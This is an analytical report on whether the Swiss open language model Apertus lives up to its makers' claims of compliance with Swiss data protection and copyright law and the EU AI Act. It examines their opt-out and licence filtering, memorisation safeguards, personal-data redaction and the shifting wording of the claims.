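# Apertus and its claims to comply with Swiss data law and EU AI Act transparency rules

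## What was claimed and what the rules require

Apertus (Latin for "open") is a family of large language models, programs that learn from text to predict and produce language. Two Swiss universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, build it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) under the Swiss AI Initiative. Many developers of "open" models publish only the weights, the numbers a model has learned, but the makers of Apertus also publish the training data, the code and the recipes. They released Apertus 1 in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (weights). According to EPFL's launch statement, *Apertus*, they trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, in more than 1,000 languages. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use it, including commercially. Apertus 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026, according to CSCS (2026). *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki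 and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the same two models with more training, about 4 trillion further tokens for the small one and 2 trillion for the large one, now including images and audio.

The makers also presented Apertus as a model that respects the law, in contrast to many other open-weight models. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) wrote in the Apertus 1 technical report, *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, that many open-weight models allegedly contain large amounts of illegal material, gathered without regard for the owners' access rights. The strength of the makers' claims about their own model varies between their documents.

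### The claims, from weakest to strongest

The launch statement has the most careful wording. It describes Apertus as developed "with due consideration to" Swiss data protection law, Swiss copyright law and the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act. Swisscom, the telecommunications company that is the project's strategic partner, published the same sentence. A developer can give a law due consideration and still fail to comply with it, and it is hard to see what would refute the claim other than proof that nobody had looked at the laws at all. The claims that follow are easier to check: that the training corpus contains only publicly available data, and that the makers filtered it to honour websites' opt-outs, even retroactively, and to remove personal data.

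Hernández-Cano and colleagues went further, describing their filtering choices as "designed to yield" models that comply with "data provisions of the EU AI Act and similar regulations". This wording still presents compliance as an aim, but elsewhere in the same report they call the models "data-compliant" without qualification. Two of the project's listed advisers come from the law firm Vischer. This makes it more believable that the team took the law seriously, but listing them as advisers is not a legal opinion that the model complies.

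The makers made their boldest claim on the model card, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus-70B-2509*, the page that accompanies the model on the download platform Hugging Face. They wrote there that the model "uses only fully compliant and open training data". This wording drops the qualifier "designed to" and no longer names the law the data complies with. Further down, the card lists "Compliant" as a key feature and explains it as respecting the opt-outs of data owners and avoiding memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce passages of its training data word for word. Read generously, "compliant" refers only to these two technical measures, but taken at face value it is a legal claim about all 15 trillion tokens of training data.

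Others made the claim even stronger. A September 2025 newsletter item, *Swiss universities unveil fully open source AI model*, changed "due consideration" to "ensuring compliance" and attributed that compliance to the model's openness. This reasoning is wrong, because publishing a dataset does not make it lawful. swiss.tech's *Switzerland launches its first open and transparent AI model* added that, according to the developers, Apertus was the first major model to comply with the AI Act's transparency requirements. The launch statement contains no such sentence, and swiss.tech cites the Apertus website as its source.

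The Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW) makes the strongest version of the claim. Its article *Compliant by design* calls Apertus "the only large language model that is fully compatible with" the AI Act and local data protection laws, and says it respects European copyright laws. This extends the claim from the Act's transparency duties to the whole Act, and from Swiss to European copyright law. Calling Apertus the only such model also requires a comparison with every other model, which the article does not provide. The article also calls Apertus the world's first fully open large language model, although Hernández-Cano and colleagues themselves credit several earlier groups, including EleutherAI and Allen AI, with open models of this kind. The article is not an outsider's assessment, since SATW names as its expert Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich, who is one of the project's advisers.

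Some retellings stayed close to the original. Ibrahim (2026) wrote in the Swissinfo article *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype* that the makers designed the model with data protection rules and the AI Act "in mind", which is about as strong a claim as the original wording, "due consideration", supports.

### How the wording changed in 2026

In June 2026 the project's website, Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, still carried the heading "Compliant at Scale". Under it the makers described Apertus as "Built to meet EU AI Act requirements", saying that it respects opt-outs, removes personal data and prevents memorisation. The hosting company FriendliAI keeps a copy of the June model card for Apertus Mini, a set of 16 small models derived from Apertus 1, which also referred to a "fully-open and compliant" ecosystem.

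By November the heading was "Responsible at Scale", and the passage no longer mentioned the AI Act. This version of the site, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science*, still lists the same three measures but describes them as "innovative techniques to" achieve their ends. The June text had stated outright that the model achieves them.

The July model card, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, has similar changes. "Fully compliant and open training data" became "fully open training data", the key feature "Compliant" became "Responsible Development", and the promise to respect opt-outs gained the words "where possible". The release statement, EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, does not claim that the model complies with any law. On compliance, it refers only to supporting "organisations' governance and compliance efforts", meaning those of the organisations that use Apertus.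 In their October report, Xu and colleagues describe the development as "guided by" Swiss and European ethical and regulatory standards, which is close to the original wording.

The makers gave no reason for the change on the website, on the model card or in the release statement. Legal advice, a change in the data or a copywriter's preference could each have led to the same edit, so the edit doesn't show which, if any, was the reason. The change also didn't extend to the default system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a user's first message. That prompt still contains the claim that Apertus 1.5 learned from "legally-compliant data", as the version in LM Studio's *apertus v1.5* shows.

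### What the AI Act asks, and of whom

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) does not bind Switzerland, which is not an EU member, but it can apply to Swiss developers. The Act puts its duties on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a general-purpose AI model and places it on the EU market, wherever they are based. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that the supply can be paid or free. A free download available in the EU is therefore enough, provided the activity counts as commercial. Whether it does is arguable for two public universities, but the makers of Apertus have not contested the point. In the EU form for Apertus 1.5, the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for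 General-Purpose AI models* (2026), they name the institute as provider and give 14 July 2026 as the date of placement on the Union market.

Apertus is also plainly a general-purpose AI model, the Act's term for a model that can do many different tasks and go into many different products. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the Commission's guidelines use training with more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) as a marker of such models. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Even the smaller Apertus, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, exceeds the threshold, at 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or about 7 × 10^23 operations.

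Providers of such models have four main duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out in points (a) to (d) of the first paragraph:

- **(a) Technical documentation.** The provider draws up an account of the model, including how it was trained and tested and how it scored, keeps it current, and hands it over on request to the AI Office (the Commission's unit for supervising these models) or to national authorities.
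- **(b) Information for downstream developers.** Companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems must get enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act.
- **(c) A copyright policy.** The provider puts in place a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular to identify and honour the opt-outs by which rightsholders can withdraw their works from automated analysis.
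- **(d) A public summary.** The provider publishes a "sufficiently detailed" account of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Article 53(2) exempts open-source models from points (a) and (b) if the licence allows people to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and if the weights, the architecture and information on usage are public. Apertus 1 fits this description well. There is a small doubt about Apertus 1.5, because users must now accept an acceptable-use policy and share an email address before downloading it. The exemption depends on whether a licence with these requirements is still "free and open-source" in the Act's sense, which is a question for lawyers. If the exemption applies, the copyright policy and the public summary are still required, along with general cooperation with the authorities.

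For an exempt open model, "the transparency obligations under the EU AI Act" mostly require publishing one form. Point (c) requires the provider to have a policy, but that policy may work badly, so having one does not certify the data. Under Article 53, no authority examines a model and declares it compliant, so "fully compliant" was the makers' own assessment.

Providers from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it, a duty listed in the law firm Hogan Lovells' chart *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). The representative answers to the AI Office on the provider's behalf and must end the mandate if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules. Paragraph 6 of *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models* exempts providers of openly licensed models from this duty too. The Swiss National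 AI Institute names no representative in its form, which is allowed only if the open-source exception covers Apertus 1.5, and the download conditions leave that in doubt.

Neither exemption applies to models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from others with an equivalent impact. Providers of such models must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure against attack. The compliance guide *GPAI models* puts the threshold at 10^25 training operations, above which the law presumes systemic risk.

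Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that pretraining the 70-billion-parameter model took 6.74 × 10^24 operations, about two thirds of the threshold. By the rule of thumb, the 2 trillion tokens added for Apertus 1.5 took another 0.84 × 10^24, bringing the total to about 7.6 × 10^24. Post-training, the shorter phase that teaches a model to follow instructions, adds to this total but would have to increase it by almost a third to reach the threshold. A model below the threshold can still count as systemic if its impact is great enough. That seems unlikely for Apertus, which one of its commercial users, quoted by Ibrahim, judged to be about two years behind the best American models at its launch.

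The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to every model that reaches the market after that day. Apertus 1 came out a month later, so its makers had no grace period. Latham & Watkins' account of the rules implies that a July 2025 release would have given them until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026, nine days after the announced release of Apertus 1.5. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU amended parts of the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no change to Article 53.

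### The Code of Practice

A provider must be able to show that it meets these duties, and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is one ready-made way to do so. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the AI Office published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright and, for systemic-risk models only, safety and security. Signing is voluntary. According to Latham & Watkins, signatories to the copyright chapter promise, among other things, to use only crawlers that obey robots.txt, the file that sets out what crawlers may take from a website, and to give rightsholders a contact for complaints. The transparency chapter's measures do not apply to exempt open-source models.

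The Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, recognises that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Signatories gain a familiar format and, according to Latham & Watkins, some credit when the AI Office sets a fine. A provider that does not sign must show by other adequate means that it complies, and must explain this to the AI Office. This applies to the makers of Apertus, who answer "No" in the form for Apertus 1.5 when asked whether they have signed. A reader could easily assume that they have, because their model cards link to a document headed "Code of Practice".

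### The two Swiss statutes

The other two laws in the launch statement apply to the makers in Switzerland, whether or not the model is on the EU market. The Federal Act on Data Protection (FADP) governs how private parties and federal bodies may handle personal data, which is information about an identified or identifiable person. The Swiss Copyright Act gives authors the exclusive right to decide whether and how others copy and use their works, subject to a list of exceptions.

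In the launch statement, Apertus's makers referred to Swiss copyright law, but Article 53 of the AI Act requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law. Under a recital of the Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, providers should adopt such a policy wherever the copying for training took place, which in this case would include a supercomputer in Lugano. Recitals are not binding, and the Code's drafters dropped an earlier reference to this one. Latham & Watkins consider it unclear how far anyone could enforce the recital. A provider could therefore train a model lawfully under Swiss copyright law and still fail to meet the EU duty, or the reverse.

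## The copyright claim

To address copyright, the makers of Apertus removed data from websites that refuse AI crawlers, kept restrictively licensed datasets out of post-training, and changed the training method so that the model would memorise less. None of these measures involved asking authors for permission. Copyright normally covers a web page even without a notice, so much of Apertus's training data is protected. The claim therefore depends on how well the makers handled objections and whether the law let them use the rest of the protected work.

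### The retroactive opt-out

Apertus 1 learned mostly from FineWeb, FineWeb-2 and similar public collections of web text, which draw on crawls going back to 2013. Old crawls create a problem of timing. A newspaper that began refusing AI crawlers in 2024 had no such rule in 2016, and its 2016 pages are still in the collections. According to Hernández-Cano and colleagues, developers who take account of robots.txt at all usually apply it as it stood on the day of the crawl. They applied it with hindsight instead:

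1. They ranked web domains by how much text each contributes to FineWeb and FineWeb-2, and took the top million English and the top million non-English domains.
2. They fetched the robots.txt file of every domain they could still reach, as it stood in January 2025. Some domains were on both lists and some sites had gone offline, so they ended up with fewer than two million files.
3. They checked each file for rules against AI crawlers.
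4. Where they found a block, they deleted the site's content from all the crawls of 2013 to 2024.

If a site had no robots.txt file available, the developers treated its text as usable. The filter removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages.

This goes well beyond the usual practice, but it misses a lot. A ranking by volume covers most of the text on the web but not most of the people who write it, and nobody checked the robots.txt of a small blog or village newspaper outside the two lists. The filter also removes sites rather than individual works, so if a newspaper blocks AI crawlers and a forum user pastes in one of its articles, the forum's copy stays. Some owners object in other ways, such as in their terms of use or by letter, which a program that reads only robots.txt will not detect. Hernández-Cano and colleagues write in their introduction that they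 excluded documents "whenever their owners have opted out of AI crawling through robots.txt", but this is true only of the domains they checked.

They also ran the small-scale experiments that guided their choice of data without the filter, and later repeated most of them with it.

### The licence filter and its cost

The makers were stricter about post-training data, accepting only datasets whose licences expressly allow redistribution and commercial use, such as Apache 2.0 or the Creative Commons attribution licence (CC-BY). They rejected datasets with non-commercial, unclear or "share-alike" licences, the last of which require anyone who adapts a work to share it under the same terms. When a dataset combined several others, they also checked the licence of each part, because people who compile datasets sometimes put a permissive licence on material that never had one.

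To measure the effect of the licence filter, Hernández-Cano and colleagues fine-tuned a partly trained 8-billion-parameter model on versions of Tulu 3, a public collection of instructions and answers, with and without the filter. They report that with the filter, the average score across 13 benchmarks fell by 5.8%, from 0.443 to 0.417, and the score on one strictly marked version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell from 0.513 to 0.253.

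The average seems to be a mistake. The figures 0.443 and 0.417 are the scores for one benchmark, BBQ, which tests for social bias. The mean of all 13 columns fell from 0.466 to 0.435, or by about 6.7%. Two versions of MMLU account for all of that drop, and the other eleven benchmarks average about 0.46 both with and without the filter. The filter may have removed the examples that taught the model how to answer MMLU's kind of question, though the experiment can't confirm this.

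The filter may also have missed data it should have removed. The final post-training mixture includes about 884,000 questions and answers based on Wikipedia, whose text carries a share-alike licence. The examples may reuse too little of the text for the licence to matter, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues do not discuss this.

### Goldfish loss

In ordinary training, a model predicts each next token in a passage, and its weights are adjusted towards the right answer. If the same passage comes up often enough, the model can learn to reproduce it. Goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of this adjustment. The model still processes them, but it gets no feedback on its predictions of them. Apertus's developers left out one token in 50, or about 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens. If the model later starts to reproduce a passage, it reaches a token that it never learned to predict there,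 and a wrong prediction should make the rest of its output differ from the original.

For this to work, the gaps have to fall in the same places every time. If they were random, the model would learn from a second reading what the first had left out. The software therefore uses a fixed calculation (a hash) on the 50 tokens before each token to determine whether to skip it, so the same 50 tokens always give the same result.

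In the EU form for Apertus 1.5, the Swiss National AI Institute writes that the technique "disables verbatim memorization of text sequences longer than 50 tokens". This claim is too strong, because the gaps are 50 tokens apart only on average. If their positions are effectively random, the chance that a stretch of 50 tokens (roughly 37 words) has no gap is 0.98^50, or about 36%. For 100 tokens, it is about 13%. A gap also doesn't always prevent recitation, because the model can often predict the missing word from the rest of the sentence.

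### The memorisation test

To test the method, Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted passages in the training data from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright books, as a stand-in for protected books. They planted different groups of passages between 1 and 128 times and did not plant another group, which they used for comparison. After training, they gave the model the first 50 to 5,000 tokens of a passage and had it write the next 500. They scored the overlap with the real text using Rouge-L, which measures how much of the original appears in the same order, even if other words come in between.

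The planted passages scored almost the same as those left out of training. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the average score was 0.178 for passages left out and 0.188 for those included 128 times. The longest run of matching text grew only from 1.0% to 1.3% of the passage.

A low score can also mean that the model wrote nonsense, and the model tended to repeat itself when it always chose the most likely next token. The researchers therefore reran the test with some randomness in the choice of tokens. The model's vocabulary became almost as varied as that of the books, and the overlap stayed low, at 0.175 for unseen passages and 0.180 for those seen 128 times.

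The exceptions matter more for copyright than the averages. Of 10,672 planted passages, 22 scored 0.7 or higher, all from famous texts, including Keats's poems, Shakespeare's plays, the US Constitution and the Bible. These texts also appeared many times in the web data, in slightly different versions. Even a different line break changes the hash and moves the gaps, so the model can learn from one copy what it missed in another.

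Twenty-two passages are only 0.2% of the total. But the copies planted for the test were identical, which is the easiest case for Goldfish loss. Popular works under copyright, such as song lyrics or a much-quoted news story, circulate in many slightly different copies, as Shakespeare's works do. The test is therefore good evidence that Apertus will not recite an obscure novel, but much weaker evidence that it will not recite a hit song. It also covers only word-for-word copying, and a new story about another author's characters can infringe copyright too.

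### Is the training lawful in Switzerland?

*Das Training von KI-Sprachmodellen mit fremden Inhalten und Daten aus rechtlicher Sicht* (Rosenthal and Veraldi, 2025) makes the main argument that training a language model on protected works is in principle already lawful under Swiss law. Hernández-Cano and colleagues cite the article as their legal assessment, but it is not an outsider's opinion, since David Rosenthal and Livio Veraldi are the two Vischer lawyers among the project's listed advisers.

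They make several arguments, so that if a court rejects one, the next can still hold. The first is that training does not "use" a work in the sense of copyright law, because copyright reserves to the author those acts that let people enjoy a work, and nobody reads the copies inside a training run. They also compare training to human reading, which needs no permission. They concede that the wording of the Copyright Act at first sight suggests otherwise, as does its special exception for temporary copies, which Parliament would hardly have needed if such copies didn't count as use.

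If the copying does count, an exception has to cover it. The most promising is the science exception in Article 24d of the Copyright Act. It allows people to copy whole works for scientific research, without payment, if the technical process requires copying and they have lawful access to the works. Rosenthal and Veraldi read it as covering commercial research too. Unlike EU law, it gives rightsholders no way to opt out. It does not apply to computer programs, so Apertus's makers have to rely on the permissive licences they selected for when choosing the code in its training data.

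The main question is whether training a language model is research. Rosenthal and Veraldi argue that it is, because a model's weights record the results of a systematic analysis of how people use language, which makes the model itself a finding. They acknowledge that a leading commentary on the Act takes the opposite view of training for commercial AI, but say it gives no real reasons. A weakness of their argument is that if every trained model is a finding, then nearly all AI training is research, and the condition that the scientific purpose must outweigh any others hardly excludes anything.

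A narrower argument would be enough for Apertus. Two universities built it, published their methods and ran experiments on it that other researchers can use. If the exception covers any large language model, it probably covers this one. But its makers also built it for companies to use, with Swisscom as a partner, so a court would have to decide whether research or commercial use was the main purpose.

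The project's openness creates a further difficulty. Rosenthal and Veraldi themselves note that the exception permits only copying. Publishing a dataset of other people's texts needs a separate justification. The makers of Apertus 1 released programs that rebuild much of its pretraining data from existing public collections, which reduces the problem. For Apertus 1.5, the Swiss National AI Institute promises to make all "republished datasets" available on Hugging Face.

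On this reading of Swiss law, the robots.txt filter was largely voluntary. Rosenthal and Veraldi say that Swiss copyright law permits scraping despite a robots.txt block, as long as the pages remain technically accessible. A block matters mainly to the fallback argument that anyone who puts a text on the open web without restrictions implicitly agrees to its use for training. Treating a missing robots.txt file as permission relies on the same argument. They call implied consent an uncertain basis, partly because website operators often don't own the rights to the texts they publish.

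The official Swiss view is that only the courts can settle whether the exception applies. When Rosenthal and Veraldi wrote, they knew of no Swiss ruling even on the preliminary question of whether copies made for training count as use.

Parliament may change the rules before a court interprets them. In December 2024 Petra Gössi, a member of the Council of States, the upper house, submitted a motion to better protect intellectual property from misuse by AI. Her text would have required AI providers to obtain rightsholders' consent. The Council of States passed it in March 2025, and the lower house later passed a softer version that also takes account of research and business. A motion instructs the government to draft a bill, which parliament must then pass before the law changes. If such a law requires consent or introduces an opt-out, the kind of filtering Apertus's makers chose to do could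 become the legal minimum in Switzerland, or fall short of it.

### The EU opt-out and the Munich ruling

EU copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. It lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access, unless the rightsholder has opted out. For works on the open web, the opt-out must be machine-readable, and robots.txt is the most common form. Research organisations that copy for scientific research do not have to respect opt-outs. A provider that distributes its model commercially can't safely rely on this research exemption, so the AI Act's duty to have a copyright policy centres on opt-outs.

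Rosenthal and Veraldi think this duty requires little of a Swiss developer. Copyright is territorial, so in their view EU copyright law does not govern copying on a computer in Switzerland. The policy would only need to ensure that no training takes place in the EU and that the model's output does not infringe copyright there. Their view conflicts with the AI Act's recital on training outside the EU, which they dismiss as ignorance or a misunderstanding. If they are right, the gaps in the robots.txt filter do not breach EU law. But if the recital prevails, the filter is a weak way to "identify and honour" opt-outs because it never checks smaller sites.

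Even on their narrow reading, it still matters what text the model can reproduce, and a German ruling on this point goes against them. In November 2025 the Regional Court in Munich decided *GEMA v OpenAI*, which the German music rights society GEMA had brought over the lyrics of nine German songs that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court held that memorised lyrics are copies inside the model, even though they exist there only as numerical weights. It found that the text and data mining exception covers copying for analysis, but not these lasting copies. It also held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for the output. The judgment was open to appeal, and it does not bind courts in other EU countries or in Switzerland.

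Rosenthal and Veraldi had argued the reverse on each point. In their view, training breaks a work into fragments and destroys it, so no copy remains in the model. They compare a model to one half of a two-part glue, which sticks only when the user adds the other half, the prompt. If the Munich court is right, anyone who downloads a model that has memorised a protected song also makes a copy of the song, and people in Germany can download Apertus. In that case, Goldfish loss is legally the most important of the three measures, and its weakness with widely copied texts is the most serious gap.

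### What changed in Apertus 1.5

The makers did not update the opt-out list for Apertus 1.5. In the EU form, the Swiss National AI Institute states that it used "the same list of robots.txt" as before, from January 2025, although the pretraining data now runs to 28 April 2026. A site that began refusing AI crawlers after January 2025 may be missing from the newest crawls, if the crawler respected the refusal. Its older pages are still in the data, which is the problem the retroactive filter was meant to solve. Yet the institute also states in the form that it respects the standard machine-readable opt-outs of "all websites".

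The list is even less suited to images. Its makers ranked sites by how much text they hold, so it could easily miss a photographer's portfolio or a picture archive. The institute names two image collections, MINT-1T and pixmo-cap, as filtered for robots.txt, but says it removed only sources on the existing list and kept those it had never checked. The entries for several other large image collections, including the billion-image Recap-DataComp-1B, do not mention robots.txt filtering. The section opens with a general statement that the datasets went through opt-out filtering, so the form leaves unclear whether these collections were filtered.

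The licences have a similar problem. The institute describes a "strict policy" that excludes share-alike licences, but it lists the audio collection People's Speech as "CC-BY-SA / CC-BY", where "SA" stands for share-alike. For two other mixed collections, it notes that it used only the compliant parts, but it gives no such note for People's Speech. It may have used only the CC-BY recordings and failed to say so on the form, but the entry as written contradicts the policy.

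Rosenthal and Veraldi distinguish the licence that a compiler puts on a dataset from the permission of those who own the works inside it, and point out that copyright law generally requires only the owners' permission. GigaSpeech, another of the audio collections, carries the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and consists of audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube recordings. Its compilers can license their own work on the collection, but they can't license a podcaster's work unless the podcaster agreed.

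## The data protection claim

Unlike copyright, which protects the people who wrote the training data, data protection law protects the people described in it. Many of them wrote none of it, such as a patient in a local news story or a colleague someone complained about in a forum. They can't use robots.txt to object, because only a site's owner controls that file. To protect them, the makers of Apertus filtered some identifying details out of the data before training and have promised a filter for the model's output.

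### What the FADP requires

The Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner, who supervises compliance with the FADP, has held since November 2023 that the act applies directly to AI, although it was not written with AI in mind. This position is about AI in general, not a finding about Apertus, and it does not specify how the act's broad principles apply to a training run.

Under those principles, people must be able to recognise that someone is collecting data about them and why, and any later use must be compatible with the original purpose. The processing must be proportionate, and the data must be accurate enough for the purpose and kept no longer than it requires. A private company that follows these principles generally needs no further permission. If it breaches one, it must justify the breach by consent, a statute, or an overriding private or public interest.

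Rosenthal and Veraldi argue that training on public sources normally breaches none of the principles, because the training isn't about anyone in particular. The model learns how people use language and averages out details that appear only once or twice, which they regard as a form of anonymisation. It retains only details that recur across many sources, such as a celebrity's birthday, and they say celebrities must expect that. They also argue that this repetition satisfies the principle of accuracy, since many sources have in effect confirmed whatever the model retains. This last argument is weak, because a false accusation recurs just as often if a hundred websites copy it from one another.

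*Datenschutzrechtliche Herausforderungen bei der Entwicklung von KI-Modellen* (Thouvenin, 2025), an article in the law journal *Zeitschrift für Schweizerisches Recht*, finds that training regularly breaches the principles. Developers rarely collect the data from the people concerned, so those people don't know about it, and the developers use it for a new purpose. In Thouvenin's example, a developer may use X-rays of broken bones to train a model that detects broken bones. But training a model that can serve any purpose, as Apertus can, is not compatible with the purpose the data was collected for. He still considers such training lawful for private developers, because it normally has no consequences for the people concerned and the developer's interest therefore outweighs theirs. He would like parliament to write this into the act, or the commissioner to confirm it.

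The FADP is more lenient about data that people have made public themselves. Using such data normally doesn't violate their rights unless they have expressly forbidden it. Rosenthal and Veraldi don't rely on this rule for web data. They write that in most cases, personal data in a public source is not there with the person's knowledge and consent, and that nobody can check this case by case across a training corpus. Even on social media, people post a great deal about others.

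People can also object to the processing of their data. According to Thouvenin, an objection doesn't automatically make the training unlawful, but the developer needs a stronger interest to continue. If the objection comes after training, he thinks the developer's interest will generally prevail, because removing one person's data from a finished model is impossible or disproportionately difficult. The right to deletion applies only to an unjustified breach of the act, which he thinks training rarely involves. On this reading, people have little legal power to get their details removed from a trained model.

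### The rules for federal institutions

Thouvenin's analysis applies the rules for private developers, but ETH Zurich and EPFL are federal institutions. Rosenthal and Veraldi explain that a federal body needs a legal basis before it processes any personal data. For sensitive data, such as data about health or political views, that basis must normally be in an act of parliament. A federal body also can't justify a breach by citing its overriding interests, the justification Thouvenin's conclusion depends on.

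The two universities have a different legal basis. Article 36c of the ETH Act, which governs them, allows them to process personal data, including sensitive data, as far as a research project requires it. When federal bodies process data for research and similar purposes that don't concern particular individuals, Article 39 of the FADP also exempts them from the rule that a new use must be compatible with the original one. Thouvenin thinks general-purpose models breach this rule. In return for the exemption, federal bodies must anonymise the data as soon as the purpose allows and publish their results in a form that identifies nobody.

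The claim to comply with Swiss data protection law therefore depends, like the copyright claim, on whether building Apertus counts as research. Rosenthal and Veraldi say that it would, even if the model memorised personal data, because memorisation is one of the things ETH researchers study. They also argue that releasing a model is no different from publishing a scientific paper with its measurements. That comparison is a stretch, because companies can build customer services on a released model, which they don't normally do with a paper's measurements.

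The condition about published results is harder to meet. Thouvenin discusses the same condition in the rules for private developers and thinks that releasing a model doesn't publish the personal data inside it, as long as technical measures make extraction so laborious that nobody is likely to attempt it. A company that runs its model on its own servers can detect and block such attempts. But anyone can download Apertus and probe it in private for as long as they like, so the protection has to come from the training data and method.

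Apertus's openness also conflicts with two assumptions in the legal argument. Rosenthal and Veraldi assume that the developer does not make the source material public, and they say that developers who keep training data must restrict access to it. Hernández-Cano and colleagues published programs that rebuild the pretraining data, and they put the actual post-training examples on Hugging Face. Much of this material was already public, so the extra harm may be small. But as with copyright, the argument for training doesn't automatically cover publication.

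### What the filter removed

The filter for Apertus 1 looked for email addresses, IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet) and IBANs (the international format for bank account numbers). It used regular expressions, which are search patterns that describe the form of a text, such as some characters followed by an @ sign and a domain name. The software replaced each match with a neutral marker. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe this as a best-effort measure for hundreds of terabytes of data.

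An invented sentence shows how much is left:

> Before: Claudia Hösli, of Lindenweg 12 in Thun, has multiple sclerosis. Send cards to claudia@example.ch.
>
> After: Claudia Hösli, of Lindenweg 12 in Thun, has multiple sclerosis. Send cards to [email address removed].

The filter removes the email address but keeps the name, the street address and the diagnosis, which is the sensitive part. It would also keep a phone number. The sentence still identifies her, so it is still personal data. The makers say they remove personal data, but they remove only three kinds of identifier.

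There are good reasons not to remove all personal data. Recognising names in more than 1,000 languages is much harder than finding email addresses, and a model trained without names couldn't answer questions about Marie Curie. Rosenthal and Veraldi think proportionality requires developers to remove unnecessary personal data as far as they can with reasonable effort, and that whatever remains is acceptable. But their examples of automatic redaction include phone numbers, credit card numbers, social security numbers, addresses and names, none of which the Apertus filter targets. Swiss social security numbers all start with 756 and have 13 digits, the last of which is a check digit, so a pattern could find them about as easily as an IBAN. Reasonable effort therefore seems to require more than the filter's three patterns.

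Personal data that the filter misses matters most if the model can repeat it. The makers' memorisation results are encouraging, but they concern long passages from books. Goldfish loss offers less protection for a name and a diagnosis, which easily fit between two of the tokens it skips. Even so, the model probably won't retain a detail about a private person that appears on only one page, as Rosenthal and Veraldi argue. The people most at risk are those who were briefly in the news, such as a defendant who was later acquitted, because many pages still carry their details.

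### Code, mathematics, images and audio

The makers didn't apply the filter to code or mathematics, where it produced too many false positives. A software version number, for example, can look like an IP address. Leaving out the filter makes sense for source code, but the mathematical data includes FineMath, about 32 billion tokens that its compilers selected from ordinary web pages. Those pages can contain real personal data, such as a lecturer's email address on a course page. The code collection also includes discussions between programmers on GitHub. Any personal data that the compilers of these collections left in would have gone into training.

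For Apertus 1.5, the Swiss National AI Institute states in its EU form that it used the same filter for text. It says it filtered images for personal data "when applicable", but it mentions this step for only one of the six image collections it lists, MINT-1T. Patterns that remove email addresses from captions can't detect faces. Another collection, MedTrinity-25M, consists of medical images with descriptions, and its entry covers only the licence. Its compilers may well have removed patients' identities, but the institute doesn't say so in the form.

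The audio entries don't mention any removal of personal data. A voice can identify a person, and people also say names and addresses aloud. The risk is lower for Common Voice, which volunteers recorded, and for VoxPopuli, which contains speeches in the European Parliament, whose members expect an audience. It is higher for GigaSpeech, because the speakers in its podcasts and YouTube recordings may talk about others who never agreed to appear.

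### Deletion requests and the output filter

The Swiss AI Initiative's model card for Apertus 1 lists an email address for requests to remove personal data or copyrighted content, and refers people to the owners of the original datasets. Removing a page from a dataset can keep it out of future models, but it doesn't change a finished one. What the model learned from one page is spread across billions of weights, so there is no single entry to delete, and retraining it without that page would mean repeating a run that used up to 4,096 processors.

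The makers therefore planned to filter the model's output. In the use policy issued with the model, EPFL and its partners promise a file of hash values, which are fingerprints calculated from pieces of text. Anyone running Apertus could use software to calculate the same fingerprints from each answer and remove anything that matched. The file would not list the names in readable form. The makers strongly advise users to download the latest version every six months.

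Such a filter has limits even if it works as planned. A fingerprint matches only the exact text, so a filter that blocks "Hösli" will miss "Hoesli" unless the makers include both spellings. It could also block other people with the same name. There are few enough possible phone numbers that someone could calculate the fingerprint of every one and work out which are on the list. This would reveal some of the people who asked for privacy, unless the makers design the file to prevent it.

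In July 2026, ten months after the release of Apertus 1, its model card still said "Currently no output filter is provided". The filter is supposed to reflect deletion requests, so there may have been none to include. But anyone who followed the advice to check for one every six months would have found nothing to download.

The missing filter also weakens the legal case. Rosenthal and Veraldi concede that their balancing of interests may be wrong for some people, such as those the public has since forgotten. They answer that these people can demand a filter on the output, much as people can ask a search engine to hide certain results about them. This works for a search engine because one company runs it and can hide a result for everyone at once. Apertus runs wherever someone has installed it, and under the use policy each user is responsible for the personal data they process. Someone like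 Claudia Hösli would have to find out who runs the model and approach each of them.

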